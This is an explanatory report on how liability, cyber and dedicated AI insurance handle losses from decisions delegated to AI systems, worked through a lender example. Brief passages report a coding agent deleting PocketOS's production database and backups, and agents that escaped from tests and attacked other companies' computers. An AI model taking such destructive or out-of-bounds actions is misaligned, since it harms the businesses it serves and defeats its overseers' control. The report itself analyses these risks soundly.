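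A lender's insurance may not cover a borrower's discrimination claim, because the employment policy is for claims by workers and the professional policy may exclude discrimination. Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, so a firm can hold all five types and still face a claim that none of them covers.

Regulatory penalties are often uninsurable. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, doesn't let firms insure against its fines.

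The lender's supplier probably has its own professional liability insurance, but the insurer pays only what the supplier owes. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at $120,000, the lender can't recover more than that, even if the supplier has $10 million of insurance.

### The database that disappeared in nine seconds

Nobody is suing the lender over the bad loans, so its liability insurers have nothing to pay. This can matter a lot, as it did when a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026.

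PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and tracking vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single command from an AI agent to Railway, which hosted the company's data, wiped both the production data and the backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Railway later restored the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

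Suppose a company like PocketOS has professional liability insurance. If a car rental firm sues it over lost bookings, the insurer pays for the defence and any damages, up to the policy's limit. The insurer doesn't pay for the company's own losses, such as the days its staff spend rebuilding records or the subscription income it loses when customers leave. The company would need separate cover for those.

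Many cyber policies can pay to restore data and replace lost income, but often only after a security failure, such as a hack. An insurer could argue that nobody had broken into PocketOS, because the company had chosen to run the AI agent. Broader policies also cover accidental failures, usually after a waiting period. With a 12-hour waiting period, a policy would cover 18 hours of lost income from a 30-hour outage.

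The lender wouldn't get even that much, because its system never went down and its data is intact. Its loss came from lending money to people who didn't repay. *Top Insurance Brokers Point to Gaps in AI Risk Coverage*, by the AI insurance company Armilla, quotes a broker at Gallagher as saying that a traditional cyber policy doesn't necessarily cover losses from AI-based decisions.

### Policies that don't mention AI

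Insurers use the term "silent AI" for AI risks that a policy neither expressly covers nor excludes. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) compares them to "silent cyber", the hacking losses that insurers discovered they might have to pay for under old policies whose premiums didn't account for them.

If a policy doesn't mention AI, that tends to help the policyholder. A policy that covers a loan officer's careless work doesn't stop covering it because the officer used software, and courts generally read unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it. But the lender can't be sure it is covered until it claims. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, made its insurers state whether their policies cover cyber losses. Insurance Business' *The cyber market is still working out AI coverage* reports that there is no equivalent market-wide rule for AI.

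More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in silent cover, meaning policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI, according to a July 2026 report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Its co-authors included researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and one of the organisations behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells AI insurance. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* says some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign. The exact figure is also doubtful because insurers mostly don't record which claims involve AI.

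A silent policy can still fail to cover the lender if the lender described its process badly when it applied. *AI and Policy Wordings* (2026), a presentation to Lloyd's insurers by Jonathan Hopkins of the law firm DAC Beachcroft, suggests questions for application forms, including who checks the AI system's output and what qualifications they have. The lender could truthfully answer that a trained credit officer approves every decision, without mentioning that the officer handles 400 files a day.

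Under Britain's Insurance Act 2015, a business has to tell its insurer about every material circumstance it knows of, or at least enough to prompt further questions. If the business honestly but wrongly leaves something out, and the insurer would have charged more, the insurer can reduce the payment in proportion. An insurer that charged the lender $20,000, but would have charged $60,000 if it had known about the quota, has to pay only a third of each claim. If the insurer would have refused to insure the lender, it can return the premium and pay nothing. If the lender hid the quota deliberately, the insurer can pay nothing and keep the premium.

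### Three exclusions for generative AI

Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, ISO has offered three optional exclusions for generative AI. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reprints them:

- **CG 40 47** removes injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, from a general liability policy.
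- **CG 40 48** removes only personal and advertising injury from the same policy.
- **CG 35 08** removes injury and property damage from a separate policy for products and completed work.

All three define generative AI as a machine learning system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses". That definition clearly covers a chatbot. Most people would not call a credit model that returns a score generative AI, but an insurer could argue that "decline" is a response.

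The argument would hardly matter to a lender, because a wrongly refused loan isn't an injury, property damage or defamation. The lender never had this cover for its loan decisions, so the ISO exclusions change nothing there. They could matter if the lender's chatbot falsely told someone that an applicant had committed fraud. They matter much more to a builder whose AI-assisted drawing leads to a collapse.

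### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

The American insurer W. R. Berkley went much further in 2025 with an AI exclusion for its directors and officers, professional, and fiduciary policies. Fiduciary policies cover people who manage staff pensions and benefits. The exclusion applies to any claim "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the actual or alleged use of AI by any person or entity. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints the full text.

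Berkley's definition of AI includes systems that infer "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" from their input, which closely fits the lender's system. The exclusion also lists inadequate procedures or training relating to AI, so it would probably apply to a claim that the lender gave its officer too little time. It covers the use of AI by anyone, so the lender couldn't avoid the exclusion by showing that its supplier ran the system.

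This exclusion could remove both the professional cover most likely to pay a declined borrower's claim against the lender and the directors' cover that would pay for defending a shareholder lawsuit. Fenwick reports that insurers are adding similar wording to employment policies, which would affect firms that screen job applicants with AI.

The definition may also be too broad to serve the insurer's interests. Many ordinary credit scores also infer a prediction from data, so they could fall under it. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, asks whether the policyholder, or even the insurer, can tell which systems count. If a court found the definition unclear, it would probably choose the narrower reading.

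### Does the exclusion apply if a person signed off?

The wording of these exclusions doesn't make an exception for decisions that a person approved. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* discusses an AI-assisted drawing with an error that contributes to an injury. Gallagher thinks the insurer might refuse to pay under the ISO exclusion even if staff had reviewed and approved the drawing.

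*AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes a still broader exclusion, which applies to claims "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI. If the credit officer had made the decision without AI but used a chatbot to write the rejection letter, the insurer could try to use that wording to refuse the claim.

The lender's best reply is that a careless officer, rather than the AI system, caused the harm. Courts have dealt with similar arguments about two causes. In *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), a California man filed down his pistol's trigger to make it easier to fire. While he was driving over rough ground on a hunting trip, the gun went off and injured a passenger. His home insurance excluded injuries arising out of the use of a car, but the California Supreme Court made the insurer pay because filing the trigger was careless in itself and had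 nothing to do with the car.

English law is less generous to policyholders. In *Wayne Tank* (1974), a company's unsuitable equipment caught fire and destroyed a factory after someone had switched it on untested and left it overnight. The company's insurance excluded damage from the goods it supplied. The Court of Appeal held that the insurer didn't have to pay, and wouldn't have had to even if the defective equipment and the decision to leave it running had been equally important causes.

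The lender would struggle to claim on its insurance even under the Californian approach if its officer had only 72 seconds to review the file. The officer's job was to check the AI system's output, so the carelessness is hard to separate from the system. The lender would have a better case if the officer had spent twelve minutes on the file, worked out the applicant's income independently, and got it wrong. A firm with meaningful human review may therefore make better decisions and also be somewhat better insured.

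How the applicant words the claim also matters. Berkley's exclusion applies to "alleged" use of AI, so the lender could lose its cover if the applicant blames an algorithm, even one that had little to do with the refusal. A well-advised applicant might prefer to blame a careless loan officer without mentioning AI, since an insured defendant is more likely to be able to pay.

### How common are the exclusions?

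Adoption of the ISO forms seems to be growing, but there are no good figures. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, said in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the forms. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. S&P Global names American International Group, Berkley and Great American among the insurers that have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for AI, though an insurer that gets permission doesn't have to use it.

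Gallagher's *AI liability not so silent* reports that most policies still neither cover nor exclude AI explicitly. Rosanes (2026), in *Most carriers are silent on AI*, described the market similarly in September. But professional liability insurance may be changing faster. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites research by the broker Willis, which found that between January 2025 and January 2026 professional liability insurers moved from not mentioning AI towards either addressing it explicitly or excluding it completely. The Willis finding matters more to the lender, because a declined borrower's claim would most likely fall under its professional liability policy.

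McMullin said in July that there was no leading case on how courts will interpret the exclusions, and none seems to have appeared since. She expects the first disputes to be about professional and directors' policies. Jones Day advises companies to negotiate before renewal, for example by asking the insurer to exempt incidental uses of AI. That exemption would help a firm whose staff use a chatbot to tidy up letters, but not a lender that runs every application through a credit model.

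### Insurance made for AI

Other insurers sell affirmative AI cover, which states expressly what it pays for. The products differ mainly in what triggers a payment.

The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI suppliers' performance guarantees since 2018. This is one of the few kinds of cover that could help with the bad loans. If a supplier guarantees that no more than 3% of approved borrowers will default, and 5% do, the supplier compensates the lender as agreed and Munich Re covers the supplier. But all three have to agree in advance on how to measure performance, and the insurer won't want to pay for defaults caused by a recession.

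Armilla launched its cover at Lloyd's in spring 2025. The Financial Times reported then that a single mistake wouldn't trigger a payment, but that the insurance could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. On those terms, the lender's system could keep making eight errors a day without triggering a payment if its error rate was already 2% when Armilla assessed it. The limit has apparently been $25 million per organisation since January 2026, according to Insure Your Agent's *Does my business insurance cover AI errors*, which is a much less reliable source than an actual policy.

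Testudo, which also sells through Lloyd's, comes closer to covering an individual error. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes Testudo's planned terms, which cover other people's financial losses from negligent errors in AI output. This would suit a lender that uses a language model to read payslips, though perhaps not one whose error came from an ordinary scoring model. Testudo doesn't require a lengthy audit, but it won't yet insure companies that build or customise generative AI. Its policy is "claims-made", so the claim has to arrive while the policy is in force. A lender that cancelled the policy this year might have no cover if an applicant discovered next year that it had misread their salary.

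AIUC combines insurance with a technical standard and an independent audit, in which testers try to make an AI agent leak data, invent facts or do something dangerous. Fortune (2025) reports that the price of the insurance reflects how safe the system is. That gives the buyer a reason to make the system safer, but an audit of the agent alone wouldn't show how little time the lender allows for checking its output.

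Sellers rarely publish prices. Limits vary widely when insurers add AI cover to an existing policy. A London broker says in Insurance Business' *Your client's staff are pasting data into ChatGPT* that some offer it up to the policy's full limit, while one or two cap it at around £250,000.

### What insurers expect

In the second half of 2026, insurers worried most about AI agents that act without permission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their agents escaped from tests and attacked other companies' computers. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reported in August that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policies, although the incidents had caused no reported damage.

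The Financial Times reported in October that insurers were preparing for multimillion-dollar claims over AI agents. According to a Chinese summary, 金融界's *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026), insurers also feared having to pay under directors' policies if someone sued the heads of AI companies over what their models did.

AI-related claims are still modest. In November the insurer Allianz said it was tracking claims worth millions of euros, including some over car accidents and some from shareholders who say executives misled them about AI. Allianz estimates that these cases could cost the whole industry about $100 million (LiveNews.co.nz, *Allianz*, 2026). In current claims data, AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of commercial insurance losses.

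Allianz thinks the true losses are larger, because insurers file many of them under headings such as cyber or product liability. Most insurers aren't yet set up to track claims involving AI, according to Hinton (2026) in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*. Allianz's view is plausible, but nobody can check it without such tracking. Its examples aren't about employees approving bad decisions, so they are little help in working out what to charge the lender.

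The insurance broker Lockton warns that autonomous transactions could lead insurers to assess and price risks differently as human safeguards become less effective, according to *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026). An insurer that had seen how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers caught might give the lender no discount for an officer who has 72 seconds to review each file.

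## Could insurance carry the responsibility that the person signing off cannot?

Insurance could pay for most of the harm from delegated decisions, but only if victims have a right to the money and the insurer can tell how well people review the decisions. Insurance can't take over blame, punishment or the duty to explain a decision to the person it harmed.

Under the basic proposal, an insurer covers the decisions a firm delegates to an AI system and pays anyone who loses money because a decision was wrong. The firm pays a premium that reflects how often this is likely to happen, so it costs more to delegate to a bad system, or to a good one that nobody checks properly. The credit officer's $30,000 in savings would no longer matter, because nobody would need to collect from the officer.

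### Voluntary, compulsory or no-fault?

In the mildest version, firms choose whether to buy insurance. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, compares this to Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia, which rewarded people for building more safely. Dattani and Kvist co-founded the AI insurance company AIUC, and Trout works with it, so all three have a stake in the idea. This version would mostly protect the lender, because a declined applicant usually has no legal claim for the insurer to pay.

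A second version makes insurance compulsory. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law making operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and requiring them to insure that liability. The law would have covered some purely financial losses, up to €1 million, but the European Commission never proposed it in that form. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests that regulators set a minimum level of insurance, with higher premiums for systems that act more independently. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes letting regulators require insurance or a bond from high-risk providers of AI agents before certifying them.

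The most detailed case for compulsory insurance comes from Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. The proposed requirement would apply to a few major AI developers, cover only catastrophes, and bar the developers from using a "pure captive", an insurer owned by the company it insures. Trout considers a broad and shallow requirement worse, so this is not an argument for making every lender insure its loan decisions.

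The third version is a fund that pays victims regardless of who was at fault. Workers' compensation in the United States works much like this. States require employers to carry insurance, and injured workers can claim on it without proving that their employer was careless. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue say in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* that these schemes reduce injuries more effectively than negligence suits or direct regulation. The European Parliament suggested a compensation fund for harm from robots in 2017.

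A no-fault scheme would do the most for the applicant whose salary the system misread. But as with a rule like the one for cars, someone would have to define which refusals count as wrong, perhaps only those that depended on a factual error.

### What would the premium reward?

In the earlier lender example, token review of the 10,000 decisions leaves $950,000 of expected harm and careful review leaves $400,000. Suppose the insurer adds 30% to the expected claims for its expenses, profit and the risk of a bad year.

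| Review | Cost of review | Premium if every victim gets paid | Total | Premium if one victim in ten claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | $10,000 | $1,235,000 | $1,245,000 | $123,500 | $133,500 |
| Careful | $200,000 | $520,000 | $720,000 | $52,000 | $252,000 |

If every victim gets paid, careful review cuts the premium by $715,000 and costs $190,000 more. The insurer wouldn't have to pass on the full saving, since a discount of about 16% on the token premium would be enough to make careful review worthwhile. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections.

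If only one victim in ten claims, though, no discount would persuade the lender to pay $190,000 for better review, because the token premium is then only $123,500. A Californian working group on AI policy had suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they cause. Weil and Arnold (2025) replied with the general point that insurance probably won't work without liability. An insurer passes on the cost of the claims it expects, and it doesn't expect claims from people who never find out that they were wronged.

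The premium also has to depend on the risk of harm. If it rises with a system's independence, as *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* proposes, a lender could lower it by having an officer click "confirm" on every file, which would make the system look less independent but leave applicants barely any safer.

### When the insurer can't see the review

Once the insurer pays for errors, the lender has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard.

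Suppose an insurer covers many lenders, half of which review carefully, but can't tell which half. It charges them all the average premium, $877,500. Any careful lender can save $190,000 by switching to token review without raising its own premium. If they all switch, the premium rises to $1,235,000 and every lender pays more than before. Some careful lenders may drop their insurance instead, since they pay $877,500 to cover $400,000 of expected harm. That leaves the insurer with the careless ones, a problem known as adverse selection.

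One remedy is to make the lender pay part of each loss. Careful review costs $190,000 and prevents $550,000 of harm, so the lender would have to pay about 35% of every loss before the review was worth its cost. This works without any monitoring, but the lender would have much less insurance.

The insurer could also refuse to pay if the lender broke a condition, such as a minimum review time. The applicant would then lose out because of the lender's breach, unless the law required the insurer to pay the applicant first and recover the money from the lender, as it often does for compulsory car insurance.

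The insurer would do better to measure the review itself. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests asking firms how often people override the system. This is a weak measure, because a low rate can mean either a good system or a token review. The paper also recommends testing a system under realistic conditions and using the results in place of missing claims data. The insurer could test the officer in the same way. If it planted 50 errors in the queue, a token reviewer would catch two or three and a careful one about 30. The insurer would have to spread the errors over the year without warning the lender, or the officer might be careful only during the test.

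Some proposals rely on the system's own records. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) links an agent's observed behaviour, its setting and the customer's exposure to the losses an insurer would cover. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that whoever sees most of what an agent does can best price the risk and also reduce it. It proposes a charge for each use of the system, plus a premium that depends on how hard the task is to verify. Its argument suggests that the supplier should be the insurer, or at least the insurer's partner. But the supplier's records may show only that someone approved a file, with little information about how many other files were waiting.

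### Fifty lenders with the same faulty model

Insurance works best when losses are independent, so that premiums from many policyholders cover the losses of a few. Lenders that buy the same system have losses from its errors at the same time.

Suppose an insurer covers 50 lenders, and each has a 2% chance a year of a faulty update that causes $400,000 in claims. If they all use different systems, the insurer can expect about one such loss a year and will very rarely see more than four. If they all use the same system, the insurer has no such losses in most years, but about once in 50 years it faces $20 million in claims at once.

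Losses average $400,000 a year in both cases, and with a 30% loading the insurer collects $520,000 a year in premiums. It would need more than 38 years to collect $20 million, so it has to keep a lot of capital available. If that capital costs 8% a year, holding $20 million costs $1.6 million a year, about three times the premiums.

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI agents play firms choosing among insurance quotes. It allows for costs like these by using a multiplier of 2.95 to include expected losses, extreme losses, expenses and the cost of capital in premiums. The multiplier is an assumption, but if it is even roughly right, a 30% loading is far too low.

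Many businesses rely on the same AI systems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that three companies' models account for more than 80% of business use of the most advanced AI. Many developers keep a second company's model ready as a backup, which helps if the first model stops working, but not if it keeps running and gives wrong answers.

If a court ruled that 72 seconds isn't a real review, lenders with different systems could also face claims at the same time. Unexpected changes in the law helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

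An insurer can limit its exposure by excluding faults in the underlying model, but this leaves the lender without cover for the errors it can least control. The exclusion is also hard to apply, because someone has to work out whether the mistake came from the model or from the way the supplier set it up. That may require detailed records and rerunning the same inputs.

### Reinsurers and governments

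Insurers pass part of their large risks to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. A reinsurer could absorb the $20 million easily if its other risks were unrelated, such as hurricanes and shipwrecks. It would be less comfortable if ten of the insurers it covered had customers using the same credit model. Cyber insurers already pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers.

Some people want the state to help cover the largest losses. The usual precedent is the American scheme for nuclear accidents, in which private insurance pays roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests something similar for AI catastrophes that cost more than about $50 billion. Losses from a faulty credit model used by 50 lenders would be far below that threshold, and a state guarantee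 would give lenders less reason to diversify their suppliers.

### Pricing without a record

Insurers normally set prices using years of claims data, but an AI system may change several times before the claims come in. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that claims data will therefore lose its value quickly, and that insurers should pool it instead of guarding it.

Insurers have managed with little data before. They once estimated that a serious nuclear accident would happen about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report put the figure at once in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was of the right order of magnitude. But the insurers had engineers inspecting the plants, and reactor designs don't change every few months, as AI systems can.

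A lender's wrong refusals are harder to price than either of these, because few of them produce a claim. An insurer with even 20 years of perfect claims records might learn only that declining good applicants costs almost nothing in claims. Under a no-fault scheme, it would have to pay for regular rechecks of refused applications to learn the risk it was insuring.

### Are insurers good regulators?

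Many supporters hope that insurers would also make firms safer. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers often know more about risk than government agencies do, and have money at stake. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, charge less and win customers. If the insurer offers a discount for the precaution instead of requiring it, each firm can decide whether it is worth the cost, whereas a government rule usually imposes it on everyone.

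Insurers and American anaesthetists pooled data on malpractice claims to find what was going wrong, and insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for those who adopted the resulting safety practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Many people give the project much of the credit, though other things also improved over those decades.

Two other law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, are much more sceptical. Trout recounts that the sceptics point to insurers that underpriced risks to gain customers, failed to cooperate with each other, and helped policyholders avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. If insurance makes policyholders more careless and a discount undoes only half of that effect, people are still less protected than they were without insurance, even though the discount may look like regulation.

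Trout accepts that insurance reduces harm only if insurers' efforts to prevent it outweigh the moral hazard, and expects this to happen mostly with catastrophes. For small risks and faulty products, Trout thinks customers and competition already provide much of the discipline. The loan applicant's case doesn't fit either group neatly, because the loss is small but the market does little to protect applicants, who can't choose a lender by how well it reads payslips.

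An insurer's interests also differ from the applicant's. The insurer saves money if the lender makes fewer errors or if fewer applicants discover them. It might require better checks or advise the lender to explain its refusals as briefly as the law allows.

### The evidence from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest test because it also covers a fast-changing technology. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication (such as a password plus a code from a phone) standard. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that insurers could have pushed for it sooner if competition had not made them so lenient, and that doing so might have lessened the surge in ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021.

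The same publication compares insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums paid out in claims. The gap between the best and worst quarters of the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as attacks increased. The publication attributes much of the difference to stricter selection of customers and better advice. It also cites a German survey in which insured businesses' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy.

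This evidence is moderately encouraging but doesn't settle the argument. A low loss ratio can come from choosing safer customers, charging more or rejecting claims, and none of those makes anybody safer. The German businesses that bought insurance may already have been more careful. Cyber insurance also covers only 28% of the losses in an average breach at an insured business.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) extend the doubts to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. In a response published by the Institute for Law & AI, a researcher at AIUC treats it as an open question whether insurers will spread good practice or merely shield their customers from liability.

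So far, insurers have often preferred to exclude AI from coverage. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests for such exclusions, and describes this as regulating "by withdrawal".

### Insurance that checks the log

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, describes a design intended to remove disputes over claims. The provider of an AI agent makes specific promises and puts up money in advance.

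Each promise is a rule that a computer can check, such as "the agent emails only people on this list". The provider sets the amount it will pay if the rule is broken and deposits a reserve in a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that the provider can't alter. Software records the agent's actions as it works. After each action, the software sends the user a signed digital fingerprint of the record so far, which would reveal any later changes to that record.

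A user who thinks the agent broke a promise files a claim and puts down a deposit, which is meant to discourage frivolous claims. The provider has three days to send the full record to an independent verifier, who compares it with the fingerprints and runs the rule. If the agent broke the promise, the program pays the user automatically. The user also wins if the provider sends nothing or the record doesn't match the fingerprints.

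Hua and colleagues tested the rules on three existing sets of tasks for AI agents. The rules detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% when some of the agents had to record things like the user's consent in a structured form. The false alarm rate rose from 6.7% to 7.4%. In one false alarm, a user had asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife, whose address was in his message but not on the approved list.

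The overall figures make the rules look too effective, because most of the violations were successful attacks by outsiders, which the rules caught more than 90% of the time. In simulated customer service for airlines and shops, which is closer to ordinary business, the rules caught only 16–19% of bad runs at first, and about 60% with better records. The labels that defined a violation in these tests also came from AI models. People who checked a sample of 30 customer service runs agreed with 27 of the labels.

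The design is closer to a bond than to insurance, since each provider puts up its own money and nobody pools the risk. The payment is the same whether the user lost $5 or $5,000. Hua and colleagues don't work out how large the payments or reserves should be. A dishonest provider could also trigger violations in its own sessions and empty the reserve before real users claim.

In the lender's case, the promise might be that the system never recommends declining anyone whose payslip shows a different salary from the one it used. A computer could check that if something else had read the payslip correctly. It could also check that the officer had opened the payslip and kept the file open for at least twelve minutes, but not whether the officer thought about what was in it or whether the refusal was fair. The applicant would have to be registered as a claimant, and would still have to suspect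 that something had gone wrong.

### What nobody can insure

Insurance can determine who pays for a loss, but it doesn't settle who was responsible. An insurer can pay for a professional's lawyer at a disciplinary hearing, but a professional who is struck off, or a safety driver sentenced to three years of probation, has to bear that penalty personally.

Insurance can't always cover financial penalties either. Besides regulators' bans on insuring fines, some American states prohibit insurance for punitive damages. Florida, where the jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, prohibits it for a defendant's own misconduct but allows it for an employer that is liable only for an employee's misconduct. The ban is meant to make the wrongdoer feel the punishment, which wouldn't happen if an insurer paid.

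Insurance doesn't necessarily protect the approver either. After paying a claim, an insurer can often sue whoever caused the loss, as in *Lister v Romford Ice*. A policy for delegated decisions would need to rule out such suits against approvers. It should probably also stop the lender from disciplining an officer just because a claim raised the lender's premium.

The duty to explain a decision is the hardest to hand over, because the insurer doesn't know why the lender refused the loan. The insurer could help by requiring the lender to keep good records. But liability policies commonly forbid policyholders to admit fault without the insurer's consent, so an officer who discovers the misread payslip and wants to tell the applicant may have to ask the insurer first.
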